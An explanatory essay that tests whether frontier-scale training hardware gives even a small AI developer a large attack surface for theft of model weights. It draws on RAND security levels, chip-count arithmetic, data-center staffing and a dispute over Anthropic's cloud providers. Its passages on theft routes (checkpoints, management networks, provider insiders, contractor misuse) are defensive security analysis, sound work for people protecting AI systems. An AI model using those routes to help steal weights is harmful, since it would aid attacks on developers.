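# Whether frontier training compute forces a large attack surface regardless of team size

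## The argument and the terms it uses

The size of an AI company affects how hard it is to protect its models from theft. Suppose two companies, one with 50 employees and the other with 5,000, each train a large language model, a program that learns to write by processing enormous amounts of text. The models are equally large and take the same amount of computation to train. A thief has far fewer people to bribe, deceive or hack at the smaller company, so its model should be harder to steal. The objection is that both companies need the same vast quantity of hardware, and outsiders build, run and repair most of it, so a thief can go through them instead. If so, the smaller company takes on much of the larger one's risk, however few people it hires.

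An attacker would want to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, compares the two costs. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

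Developers train weights on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs. A compute provider is a company that owns or operates the machines a developer trains on. A frontier training run uses about as much computation as the largest runs of its time.

An attack surface is all the points (people, machines, software, buildings, suppliers) through which an attacker could reach a protected asset. For this question, it has two useful divisions: team exposure, which comes from the developer's own staff, devices and accounts, and infrastructure exposure, which comes from the data centers, their operators and their suppliers. The 50-person company clearly has less team exposure. The dispute is about whether it also has less infrastructure exposure, and how much that matters to a thief.

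### The case for the small team

The small-team advantage is the claim that a developer with fewer staff is harder to steal from because its team exposure is smaller. The case for it is strong because each employee brings a laptop, a phone, a set of passwords and a private life, and an attacker can target any of these. In their 2022 forum post *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim described human operators as generally the weakest part of a computing system.

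RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some insisted that securing the weights requires cutting the number of people with authorized access to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

A company with 5,000 staff can also reduce the number of people with access to its weights, but this slows its work. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, uses such restrictions as his example of how a company that ramps up security unilaterally slows its own research and products. The 50-person company has fewer people to exclude, so it should be slowed less. However, RAND notes that a developer can soften the trade-off with restricted interfaces, software that lets staff use the weights without being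 able to copy them freely. A laboratory of 5,000 in which 30 people can read the weights may well be more secure in this respect than a start-up in which all 50 can.

Headcount matters more directly for algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, which are held in code, documents and people's heads. Some insights can be passed on in a conversation at a party, whereas a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. A small research team has a real advantage in protecting insights, and the hardware objection barely weakens it.

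Some small developers have had very large budgets. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Google and Amazon when it had roughly 300 employees. Its security chief, Jason Clinton, spent more time on protecting its model weights than on anything else.

### The objection in four steps

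Set out as premises, the objection runs like this:

1. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, often at several sites.
2. These machines bring operators, technicians and suppliers, whose number depends on the amount of hardware and not on the size of the research staff.
3. Some of these outsiders can reach the weights, or can help someone who can.
4. So most of the exposure remains when the team shrinks.

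The premise about hardware would be false if a developer could reach the frontier with a small cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. But the frontier keeps advancing, and they put the growth of training computation for frontier models at about fivefold a year, so developers have been using their efficiency gains to build better models while also buying more chips. The premise need not apply to a team that is content to stay a couple of years behind. The usual counterexample is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware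 spending at well over $500 million.

The premise about people would be false if the number of outsiders grew with the developer's own size. To some extent it probably does. A company of 5,000 is likely to have more vendors, offices and cloud contracts than a company of 50, and some of the machines it relies on serve customers and aren't used for training. The premise would also be false if a handful of people could keep tens of thousands of accelerators running, because there would then be few outsiders.

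Most of the technical argument is about access. A technician who replaces a failed power supply is not obviously a route to the weights. Premise 3 would be false if encryption and isolation kept the weights unreadable to everyone who touches the machines, and stopped those people from helping anyone else read them. The second condition makes the premise easier to satisfy than it looks, because someone who never sees the decrypted weights can still open a door, plug in a device or ignore a theft. A thief can also strike before training finishes, because the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which the run can restart after a failure. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND treats additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack route.

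The conclusion does not follow automatically from the rest of the argument, because "most" is a claim about proportions. As an invented example, suppose a small company has 50 employees, a large one has 5,000, and each relies on 50,000 outsiders for its hardware. If every person is equally useful to a thief, the small company offers 50,050 targets and the large one 55,000, so shrinking the team removes 9% of the exposure. If the average outsider is only a hundredth as useful to a thief as the average employee, the outsiders count as 500, the totals become 550 and 5,500, and shrinking the team removes 90%. A long list of people who work in or near data centers therefore proves very little without evidence of what those people can do.

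Counting people may be the wrong way to measure the attack surface. RAND stresses that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, and that money spent on blocking one does not make up for a gap in another. A thief needs only one path and would sensibly take the easiest. A smaller team helps if that path runs through a researcher's laptop, because there are fewer laptops to attack, but even shrinking the company to five people would make little difference if it runs through the data center.

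The objection can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, infrastructure exposure is so large, or includes such an easy route for an attacker, that having fewer researchers makes no practical difference. On the weak reading, having fewer researchers still helps, but only up to a limit, because shrinking the team doesn't remove the exposure that comes with the hardware. The weak reading is hard to deny for anyone who buys chips from a supplier. The strong reading requires much more, namely that some outsiders have access that is about as useful to a thief as a researcher's and about as easy to get.

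### Which attacker

The answer also depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop most attackers in the category with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five attacker categories to algorithmic insights.

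| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates (OC3), and insiders, who have less money but more access | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
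| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Using another organization's infrastructure mostly helps against amateurs. RAND lists cloud providers' data centers as the physical security measure for SL1, and notes that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms. The threat model for SL2 still excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

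At SL3, a developer must also account for insiders and the full supply chain, in which RAND includes air conditioners. At SL4, the developer can no longer rely on software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, and data centers may need a different layout. At SL5, the developer should make its own hardware or buy it from an extremely reliable source. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for anyone. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, eight of which look infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. So the objection is weak if the attacker is a hobbyist, but it gets stronger as attackers get richer.

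Companies' actual positions on this scale are not public. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories had roughly finished SL2 and were working toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was her own guess from May 2025. She also gave a rule of thumb that more complex systems have a larger attack surface. This bears on the objection because hiring fewer researchers does not make a training cluster simpler.

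### Where the argument comes from

The argument above is a composite, because nobody seems to have written down all four premises in one place. Its oldest parts are in the 2022 post, where Ladish and Heim described the exposure from the team and from the infrastructure but didn't compare the two. For the team, they pointed to the 31 people credited on the paper about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, each with a laptop and some access to the models. For the infrastructure, they listed the cloud systems that run the code, the operating system (the core of Linux alone has over 20 million lines of code) and the outside vendors, which state hackers commonly attack to reach a more valuable target.

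One commenter on the post went further and described what truly secure infrastructure would require: hardware that the developer designs, manufactures, configures and operates itself, formally verified software, and no single person with full control over any machine. Each exception, such as remote manufacture or colocation (keeping servers in a third party's building alongside other companies' servers), adds a point where a compromise can start and spread through the whole organization. This is very close to premises 2 and 3. But the commenter, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, thought that only the largest security-minded companies and governments could come near this ideal. A small company would do best to rent from Google, the commenter argued, because it would get 80 to 90% of the practical protection that Google's own employees have. If that is right, a small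 team that builds everything itself could be less secure than one that lets more outsiders in.

Another reply accepted that keeping out state hackers is extremely hard but doubted that it matters much, because little of the research that advances AI capabilities spreads through espionage. A third wondered whether the risk of theft explained why nobody was paying for billion-dollar training runs. That commenter reasoned that research requiring a lot of engineering is harder to steal because it is spread over more people. This counts against the small-team advantage, though it concerns know-how more than weights.

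The closest argument to the strong reading appeared in a later debate about Anthropic. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* disputed that the company's safety policy could disregard employees of its compute providers as "insiders".

The closest statement about size comes from Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence. Forethought distinguishes attack surface that scales with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, from attack surface that scales with total size, such as people or buildings. A merged project could have more of the second kind than the projects it replaced, if it grew large enough. Grouping people with buildings is reasonable for a merger, where both tend to grow together, but a 50-person company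 with a frontier-sized cluster would have a small staff and large facilities.

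## How many accelerators and sites a frontier training run needs

The first premise is that a frontier run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, often at several sites. The number of accelerators is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Training takes a certain number of calculations, and the developer needs enough chips to finish them in the time available:

accelerators = total computation / (peak speed per chip × utilization × training time)

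Total computation is the number of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, in the run. Peak speed is the maximum listed on the chip's specification sheet. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chip reaches in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Staff size doesn't enter the calculation, so a company of 50 people needs as many chips as a company of 5,000 for the same run.

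As an example, take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At 40% utilization, each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. The answer moves a lot with the inputs:

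| Case | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| The example as given | 145,000 |
| Chips 2.5 times faster | 58,000 |
| A tenth of the computation | 14,500 |
| Faster chips and a tenth of the computation | 5,800 |
| 200 days instead of 100 | 72,000 |
| 20% utilization instead of 40% | 289,000 |

Nvidia already makes a faster chip, the GB200. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, rates it at 2.53 times an H100 in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). It rates Amazon's Trainium2 at about two thirds of an H100, so a developer using Trainium2s would need some 220,000 for the same run.

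Utilization is harder to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026) used a version of the same formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate the cost of Chinese training runs. They assumed utilization of 15 to 35% for the main phase of training, on a variant of the H100 with slower memory and connections, and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model practices on tasks and learns from its scores. At 10% utilization, the example would need nearly 580,000 chips.

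The formula gives roughly the right answer for a run that Meta described in detail. Meta put the computation for Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, for which the formula gives about 18,000 chips over 60 days. The real run used around 16,000 chips for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Chips and time are not perfectly interchangeable, though, because a run with more chips has to move more data between them every second, and past some point extra chips stop helping.

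### The largest known runs and the largest sites

The example's total of approximately 5 × 10²⁶ operations is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which Epoch lists as the largest known training run. Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Spread over 100 days, that comes to about 102,500 chips. This is lower than the example's 145,000 because Epoch's estimates of operations and H100-hours together imply that each chip ran at about 56% of the example's peak speed instead of 40%.

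Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights private. Estimates for earlier closed models are rough. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and labels the number "Speculative". If the compute used in the largest run kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. A run of that size would take 720,000 H100s or 290,000 of the faster chips running for 100 days.

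That extrapolation could easily be too high. GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training, the phase that includes reinforcement learning. But even a run the size of Grok 4's needs 58,000 of the faster chips, so the premise's "tens of thousands" seems a safe estimate and may well be too low.

The largest data centers can now hold this many accelerators. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego consumes on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is next at 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images,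 permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Ranking data centers by computing capacity instead of power changes the order, because some chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity. New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, at a capital cost of $35 billion.

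### One campus or several

The example run would occupy about a fifth of New Carlisle, and the whole campus could finish it in three weeks. Even the extrapolated run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations could be done there in about 103 days at 40% utilization. Training "often at several sites" is therefore not currently a physical requirement, which makes the single-facility rule in a draft standard for SL5 easier to meet.

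A single campus can include several buildings. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or facility operator.

A developer may still use several sites because no single one has enough free machines. SpaceX's own AI business, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic all share Colossus 2, for example. Training runs may also outgrow single sites. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little over threefold a year, while the computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Part of the difference has come from longer training, which has contributed about a third of the growth in computation since 2018, but developers cannot lengthen runs forever.

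Some training already spans multiple sites. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood notes that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, and he quotes a Microsoft executive describing a network that lets data centers in different regions work on one training job. NVIDIA markets this approach as a way around the limits on power, cooling and space at any one facility, though it has a commercial interest in customers filling more data centers with its chips.

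Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes the most ambitious proposal, a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites, each near an existing gas power plant, connected by 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable. Epoch judges it technically feasible, but had earlier forecast that single campuses would reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, enough for runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. New Carlisle has already reached 1 gigawatt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expected large runs to take place in a few large data centers unless a treaty gave developers a reason to hide them.

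For security, the number of sites probably matters more than the number of chips at each. Adding a thousand racks to an existing hall may require a few more technicians, while a second site needs its own guards, entrances, cooling controls and network equipment, and may have a different operator with different standards for vetting people. A small team that can fit its run on one campus is therefore better off doing so, even if it has to wait longer for the machines.

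Large data centers also have fixed, widely known addresses, which exposes them to physical attack as well as theft. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, Iran targeted two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, causing regional outages.

### Where the copies of the weights sit

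A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so the developer splits its weights across a group of chips. A big cluster contains many such groups, each with a full copy of the model. Each group processes a different portion of the training data and computes a gradient, a list of how much every weight should change. The groups then combine their gradients and make the same change to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Engineers call this data parallelism.

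When a developer spreads data parallelism over several data centers, the sites exchange gradients once per batch (the data the model processes between two updates). Each site holds at least one complete copy of the weights, so a thief needs to get into only one. The developer could instead split the model itself between sites so that none held all of it, but the sites would then depend on each other for every calculation, and distance would slow them down. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that each connection along the way adds a fixed delay, and that light in a fiber-optic cable travels at only two thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

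Someone who taps the cable between two sites for a minute gets little of use, because it carries gradients rather than a copy of the weights. But an attacker who has an early checkpoint and knows the training settings could in principle reconstruct the finished model by recording every later update. Encrypting the link prevents this unless the attacker has access to either end.

Link capacity is a harder problem. DeepSeek-V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. A full gradient is about the same size. Sending one over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would take two days. Epoch AI calculates that simple data parallelism over such connections would need 5,000 years to train a model of this kind. Microsoft's network between regions carries up to 400 terabits per second. A job using all of that capacity could send the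 gradient in about a fortieth of a second.

A link that can carry gradients can carry the weights just as quickly. A developer that trains on one campus can slow theft by limiting the bandwidth of its outside connection. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar limit, intended to prevent secret training runs. Chips in groups of 128 would have fast connections to each other, while each group's outside connection would be fast enough for text but far too slow for gradients. A developer that trains across several sites cannot put such a limit on the links between them.

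Reinforcement learning puts copies of the weights on more machines. The model attempts a very large number of tasks, such as writing a program that passes a test, and the developer rewards the good attempts. Developers often generate these attempts on separate machines from the ones that update the weights. Each group of generating machines needs a working copy of the current model. After an update, the developer sends out new weights, and the machines send back text and scores. Because text is small and the generators can tolerate some delay, they are easier to place at a distant site than the machines that exchange gradients every batch. However, complete weights then travel over the network repeatedly as a normal part of training, which makes a thief's copy somewhat harder to notice.

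Training software saves checkpoints to storage servers because the chips' memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Hardware fails often in a large cluster, so the software saves them repeatedly, along with the running totals it needs to resume. The storage servers are normally in the same data center as the chips because saving and reloading have to be fast, and a careful developer will also want a backup elsewhere. A checkpoint is more convenient for a thief than the live model because it is complete, stored together in a known place and still there after a restart.

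The number of copies that serve customers depends on how many people use the model and where they live, and the developer may not run the machines. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models from their own clouds, and Epoch AI estimates that this took up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total computing capacity in 2025. A 50-person company that trains a frontier model but never sells access to it needs none of these copies. It still needs the copies on the reinforcement learning machines to train the model, although they run much the same software as the copies that serve customers. Counting every data center that runs a large laboratory's model, and then assigning the total to the small team, overstates the objection.

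### Experiments before the final run

The formula covers only the run that produces the finished model, which is a small part of the computing a developer pays for. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs of released models made up 9.6% of the about $5 billion OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on things like trial runs, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

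In the example, a developer uses 145,000 chips for 100 days. If that run is a tenth of the year's research computing, the developer needs an average of about 400,000 chips all year. If the run's share is the same as MiniMax's, the developer needs about 176,000. The known fleets are larger, although they also serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that its computing over the year was split about evenly between research and serving. SpaceX's AI business, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch tracks, was using the equivalent of about 615,000.

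Experiments are the one area where a smaller team might need less hardware, because 50 researchers can probably supervise fewer experiments than 1,000 can. But a small team that runs fewer experiments risks a nine-figure sum on methods it has tested less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an argument by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that a laboratory wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to an expensive run.

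The weights of a small trial model are worth little, so experiments are less sensitive than the final run in that respect. A team can also run experiments at a separate site with no connection to the main cluster. But their code and results contain algorithmic insights, so an operator with access to these machines could learn something about the methods. The need for hardware therefore makes insights slightly harder to protect than a comparison of headcounts would suggest.

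### Models that needed less

DeepSeek reported training V3, the usual counterexample, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours. Based on the model's published size and training data, the run took a little over 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1/150 of what Grok 4 used seven months later. A cluster that size fits in part of one building, and a few people could plausibly look after it.

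DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for reinforcement learning on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. That figure understates the hardware behind R1 because the model started from V3's weights. It leaves out the more expensive phase, pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek said that post-training for V3.2, another descendant of V3, had a budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training.

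Other Chinese companies have acted as if they need more than 2,000 chips. Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei had the computing power of about 130,000 H100s by January 2026, though some of that presumably serves customers.

The best evidence against the premise is that cheaper models have closely followed the leaders. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies with far less hardware than OpenAI or Google. A team that could accept a four-month delay might therefore avoid needing much of the hardware.

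It would still be following the frontier, though. Denain and Wu point out that companies behind the frontier can skip costly exploration because they learn from publications, rumors and the leaders' own models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Denain and Wu are cautious about how much this explains, because they have only three companies to compare and Z.ai does not fit the pattern well. Even so, a follower's low spending depends partly on another company having spent heavily. Its weights are also a less attractive target, because a thief may be able to download similar ones.

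Better methods help in the same limited way. If they halve the compute needed every eight months, the example run shrinks to a tenth of its size in a little over two years and needs 14,500 chips instead of 145,000, or 5,800 of the faster kind. By then, though, a model with the same performance would no longer be at the frontier.

The last way to avoid a giant data center is to spread training over many small ones. Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis have trained models with billions of weights over the internet, using techniques that greatly reduce how much data the machines exchange. DeepSeek-V3, by comparison, has hundreds of billions of weights. Scher and Thiergart thought that improved methods could let sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. The example run would need 29 such sites. This might suit a developer trying to hide from inspectors,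 but a small team worried about theft would have to protect the same number of chips across 29 buildings.

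## The people who run and repair the machines

Every data center needs people to guard it, cool it and replace its broken parts. The objection's second premise is that the number of these workers depends on the hardware, and its third is that some of them give an attacker a way to reach the weights. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene is a useful test of both premises because the main companies there have announced who does what.

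### Who does what at Abilene

Lancium, an energy company, developed the site and its power supply. Crusoe, which builds data centers, put up the halls and runs them. Oracle leases the halls, fills them with Nvidia's chips and rents the computing to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore depends on at least four other companies for one campus, plus the contractors they hire.

How useful a company's staff would be to a thief depends on how much access they have. Some can enter the building but have no reason to go near the servers. Others can reach the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, so they can unplug a machine or remove a part. Administrators can use the management network, a separate network for starting, stopping and updating servers. It connects to a small extra computer on each server's mainboard, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which keeps working when the server has crashed.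 People with the closest access can log in to a server, or control the software that runs beneath the customer's, while the server is training a model.

| Layer | At Abilene | What the job normally involves touching |
|---|---|---|
| Site developer | Lancium | Land, power lines and substations |
| Facility operator | Crusoe | The building, its power and its cooling, as far as the rack |
| Cloud operator | Oracle | Racks, the management network and some of the software on running machines |
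| Chip vendor's engineers | Nvidia | Racks or running machines, when the operator asks for help with a fault |
| Repair technicians | Operator's staff or contractors | Racks and the parts they remove |
| Guards | Usually contractors | Doors, cameras and visitor lists |
| Tenant | OpenAI | Running machines, mostly over the network |

The last column gives the usual limits of each job. The contracts at Abilene are private and may set different limits. Liquid cooling has made one of these limits less clear, because the facility operator's pipes now run up to the chips.

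Most of these people cannot read anything on the servers. A guard is still useful to a thief, because guards decide who gets in and whether anyone reviews the camera footage. The cloud operator has by far the widest reach. Its administrators control the management network and decide which machines the customer gets, and they can do most of this remotely.

This complicates the second premise. The number of repair technicians grows with the hardware, because a person has to walk to each broken machine. The number of remote administrators grows much more slowly, because the same software can update a thousand servers or ten thousand. So the fastest-growing group is mostly limited to the racks, while a cluster half the size would need nearly as many administrators, who have the most access.

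### Why repair visits grow with the hardware

The best-known public count of failures comes from Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3, whose largest version trained on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions to the training run. It had planned 47 for maintenance and updates, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, GPU memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35.

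That is an unexpected interruption roughly every three hours. If chips fail independently and always at the same rate, interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips:

| Chips | Unexpected interruptions per day | Hardware problems per day | Hardware problems in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 8 | 6 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 47 | 37 | 3,700 |
| 145,000 (the example run) | 69 | 54 | 5,400 |
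| 400,000 (a year-round fleet for research) | 189 | 148 | 14,800 |

The assumption is crude. Newer chips may be more or less reliable than H100s, and a developer needs fewer of them for the same run. Problems in shared equipment can also take down many chips at once. Still, later evidence suggests the table is about right or somewhat low. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis and colleagues, another group at Meta, studied 11 months of records from two research clusters of A100s, an older chip than Meta used for Llama 3. They projected that a job on 131,072 chips would fail about every 14 minutes, which is equivalent to around 80 failures a day for 100,000 chips. Google wrote in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 that hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour.

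Some interruptions don't require a technician. Meta's staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, because software restarted the run after nearly every failure. Google's software keeps training on the remaining chips while the failed group recovers. A restart clears some faults, but someone has to replace a dead chip, so better software mostly lets a developer choose when the technician comes.

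A developer could even keep technicians out for the whole run and leave broken servers unrepaired. Suppose 100,000 chips sit in servers of eight, each hardware problem permanently disables one server, and the rest keep training. At Meta's rate of hardware problems, about a quarter of the servers would be disabled after 100 days. The cluster would lose about 13% of its output over the run, so the developer would need roughly 15% more chips to finish on time. For a run as expensive as Grok 4's ($490 million), the extra chips would add about $75 million.

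That is expensive but not absurd for a developer that fears theft. The developer would still have to let somebody in to fix a leaking pipe or a failed switch, and it would want the machines repaired for its next experiment. But the calculation shows that the number of visits depends partly on how much the developer is willing to spend, and a rich company with 50 employees can spend that money as easily as one with 5,000.

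### How many people a large site employs

Repairs alone do not require a large staff. If each of the 37 daily hardware problems at 100,000 chips takes two technicians two hours, the work adds up to 148 hours a day, or 18.5 eight-hour shifts. About 26 people on five-day weeks could cover those shifts, plus a few more for holidays and illness. If each problem took one technician an hour, seven people could do the work.

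Published staffing figures for Abilene cover far more than repair work, and they vary widely. Early press reports in 2025 gave about 100 permanent jobs, while projections later that year for the finished campus were closer to 1,700. The larger number presumably includes guards, cleaners, and people who look after power and cooling, while the smaller one may leave out contractors. Thousands of construction workers also worked on the site, and OpenAI began early training work in the first halls while builders were finishing the others.

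Even 1,700 is far below the 50,000 outsiders in the earlier invented example. The larger number could only make sense if it counted people in the supply chain who never visit the site. But 100 permanent workers would already be twice the staff of a 50-person developer, and Abilene would need just as many guards and technicians if OpenAI cut its research staff to 50. The second premise therefore holds for the people on site.

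### Neighbors, visitors and escorts

In a colocation building, other companies' employees are also allowed in. They should be able to reach only their own racks, which operators usually separate with cages or walls. But the developer has no say in whom the other tenants hire, and guards get used to seeing strangers in the corridors. A frontier run large enough to fill its own halls mostly avoids this problem. The smaller clusters developers use for experiments are more likely to be near other tenants.

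Short-term technicians are harder to avoid. A specialist might come for a single day to service a generator or investigate a network fault, and the developer may know only who employs them. Vetting by an outside employer has already failed Anthropic in another part of its business. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that document, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to several of Anthropic's models. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They did not get any weights, and they did not work near a data center. The incident is evidence that a developer's contractors sometimes abuse their position, but it is weak evidence of what a repair technician could achieve.

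The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides staff into five levels by how sensitive their access is. Only people at the top level may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at the second-highest level, needs continuous escort by someone from the top level, and the facility logs everything they do. All systems that need direct access to the weights sit inside this area, so the rules cover both training and serving.

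A similar rule applies to digital access. Sensitive commands involving the weights or their encryption keys require approval from two people, at least one of them from the top level, so one bribed administrator could not run them alone.

These rules would be a heavy burden for a small developer. If the 37 daily repairs take two hours each and two authorized people must be present throughout, the site again needs about 26 people with top-level clearance, whether they are the technicians themselves or escorts who watch them. A company of 50 would have to increase its headcount by more than half with highly trusted people, or rely on the provider's. Escorts also need to know servers well enough to tell a normal repair from tampering, or they will notice only the most obvious theft.

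Vetting people properly is hard too. Thiergart and colleagues propose that everyone fill in a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. People at the top two levels would also be interviewed, and those at the top level would be screened again every 13 months. They doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to counter the most capable states, and they think governments may have to help. Their version 0.1 draft describes what SL5 should require, so it is not evidence that any current site works this way.

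### The dispute over Anthropic's providers

Escorts and two-person rules protect against a dishonest technician, but much less against theft by the company that runs the site, because that company employs the escorts. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that an AI company's security for its model weights is "at most as good as" that of its compute providers.

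In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments on safety and security, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers. Habryka argued that Anthropic could not be keeping this promise against teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all host its models.

Customers can use Claude in many of the cloud providers' regions, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sit in many ordinary data centers. Anthropic probably has no cameras of its own there, and no access logs that the host could not alter. A senior executive at the host company could therefore give a team almost unlimited time with the machines, and Habryka believed that a competent team could then steal the weights without too much difficulty. He pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on the measures needed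 to protect models from people with physical access, and that most of these measures were not yet standard in data centers.

He did not think the theft was likely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. It bothered him that a company could make such a detailed promise and, in his view, not keep it, but he did not call Anthropic especially reckless.

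Jason Clinton replied for Anthropic that the company applies its ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys the relevant models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's security tier for models that could significantly help people planning serious harm.) He could not discuss particular partners. Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with the support of senior executives. Clinton answered that an amendment to the policy had addressed this.

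Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, an amendment Anthropic (2026) describes in its list of policy versions. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

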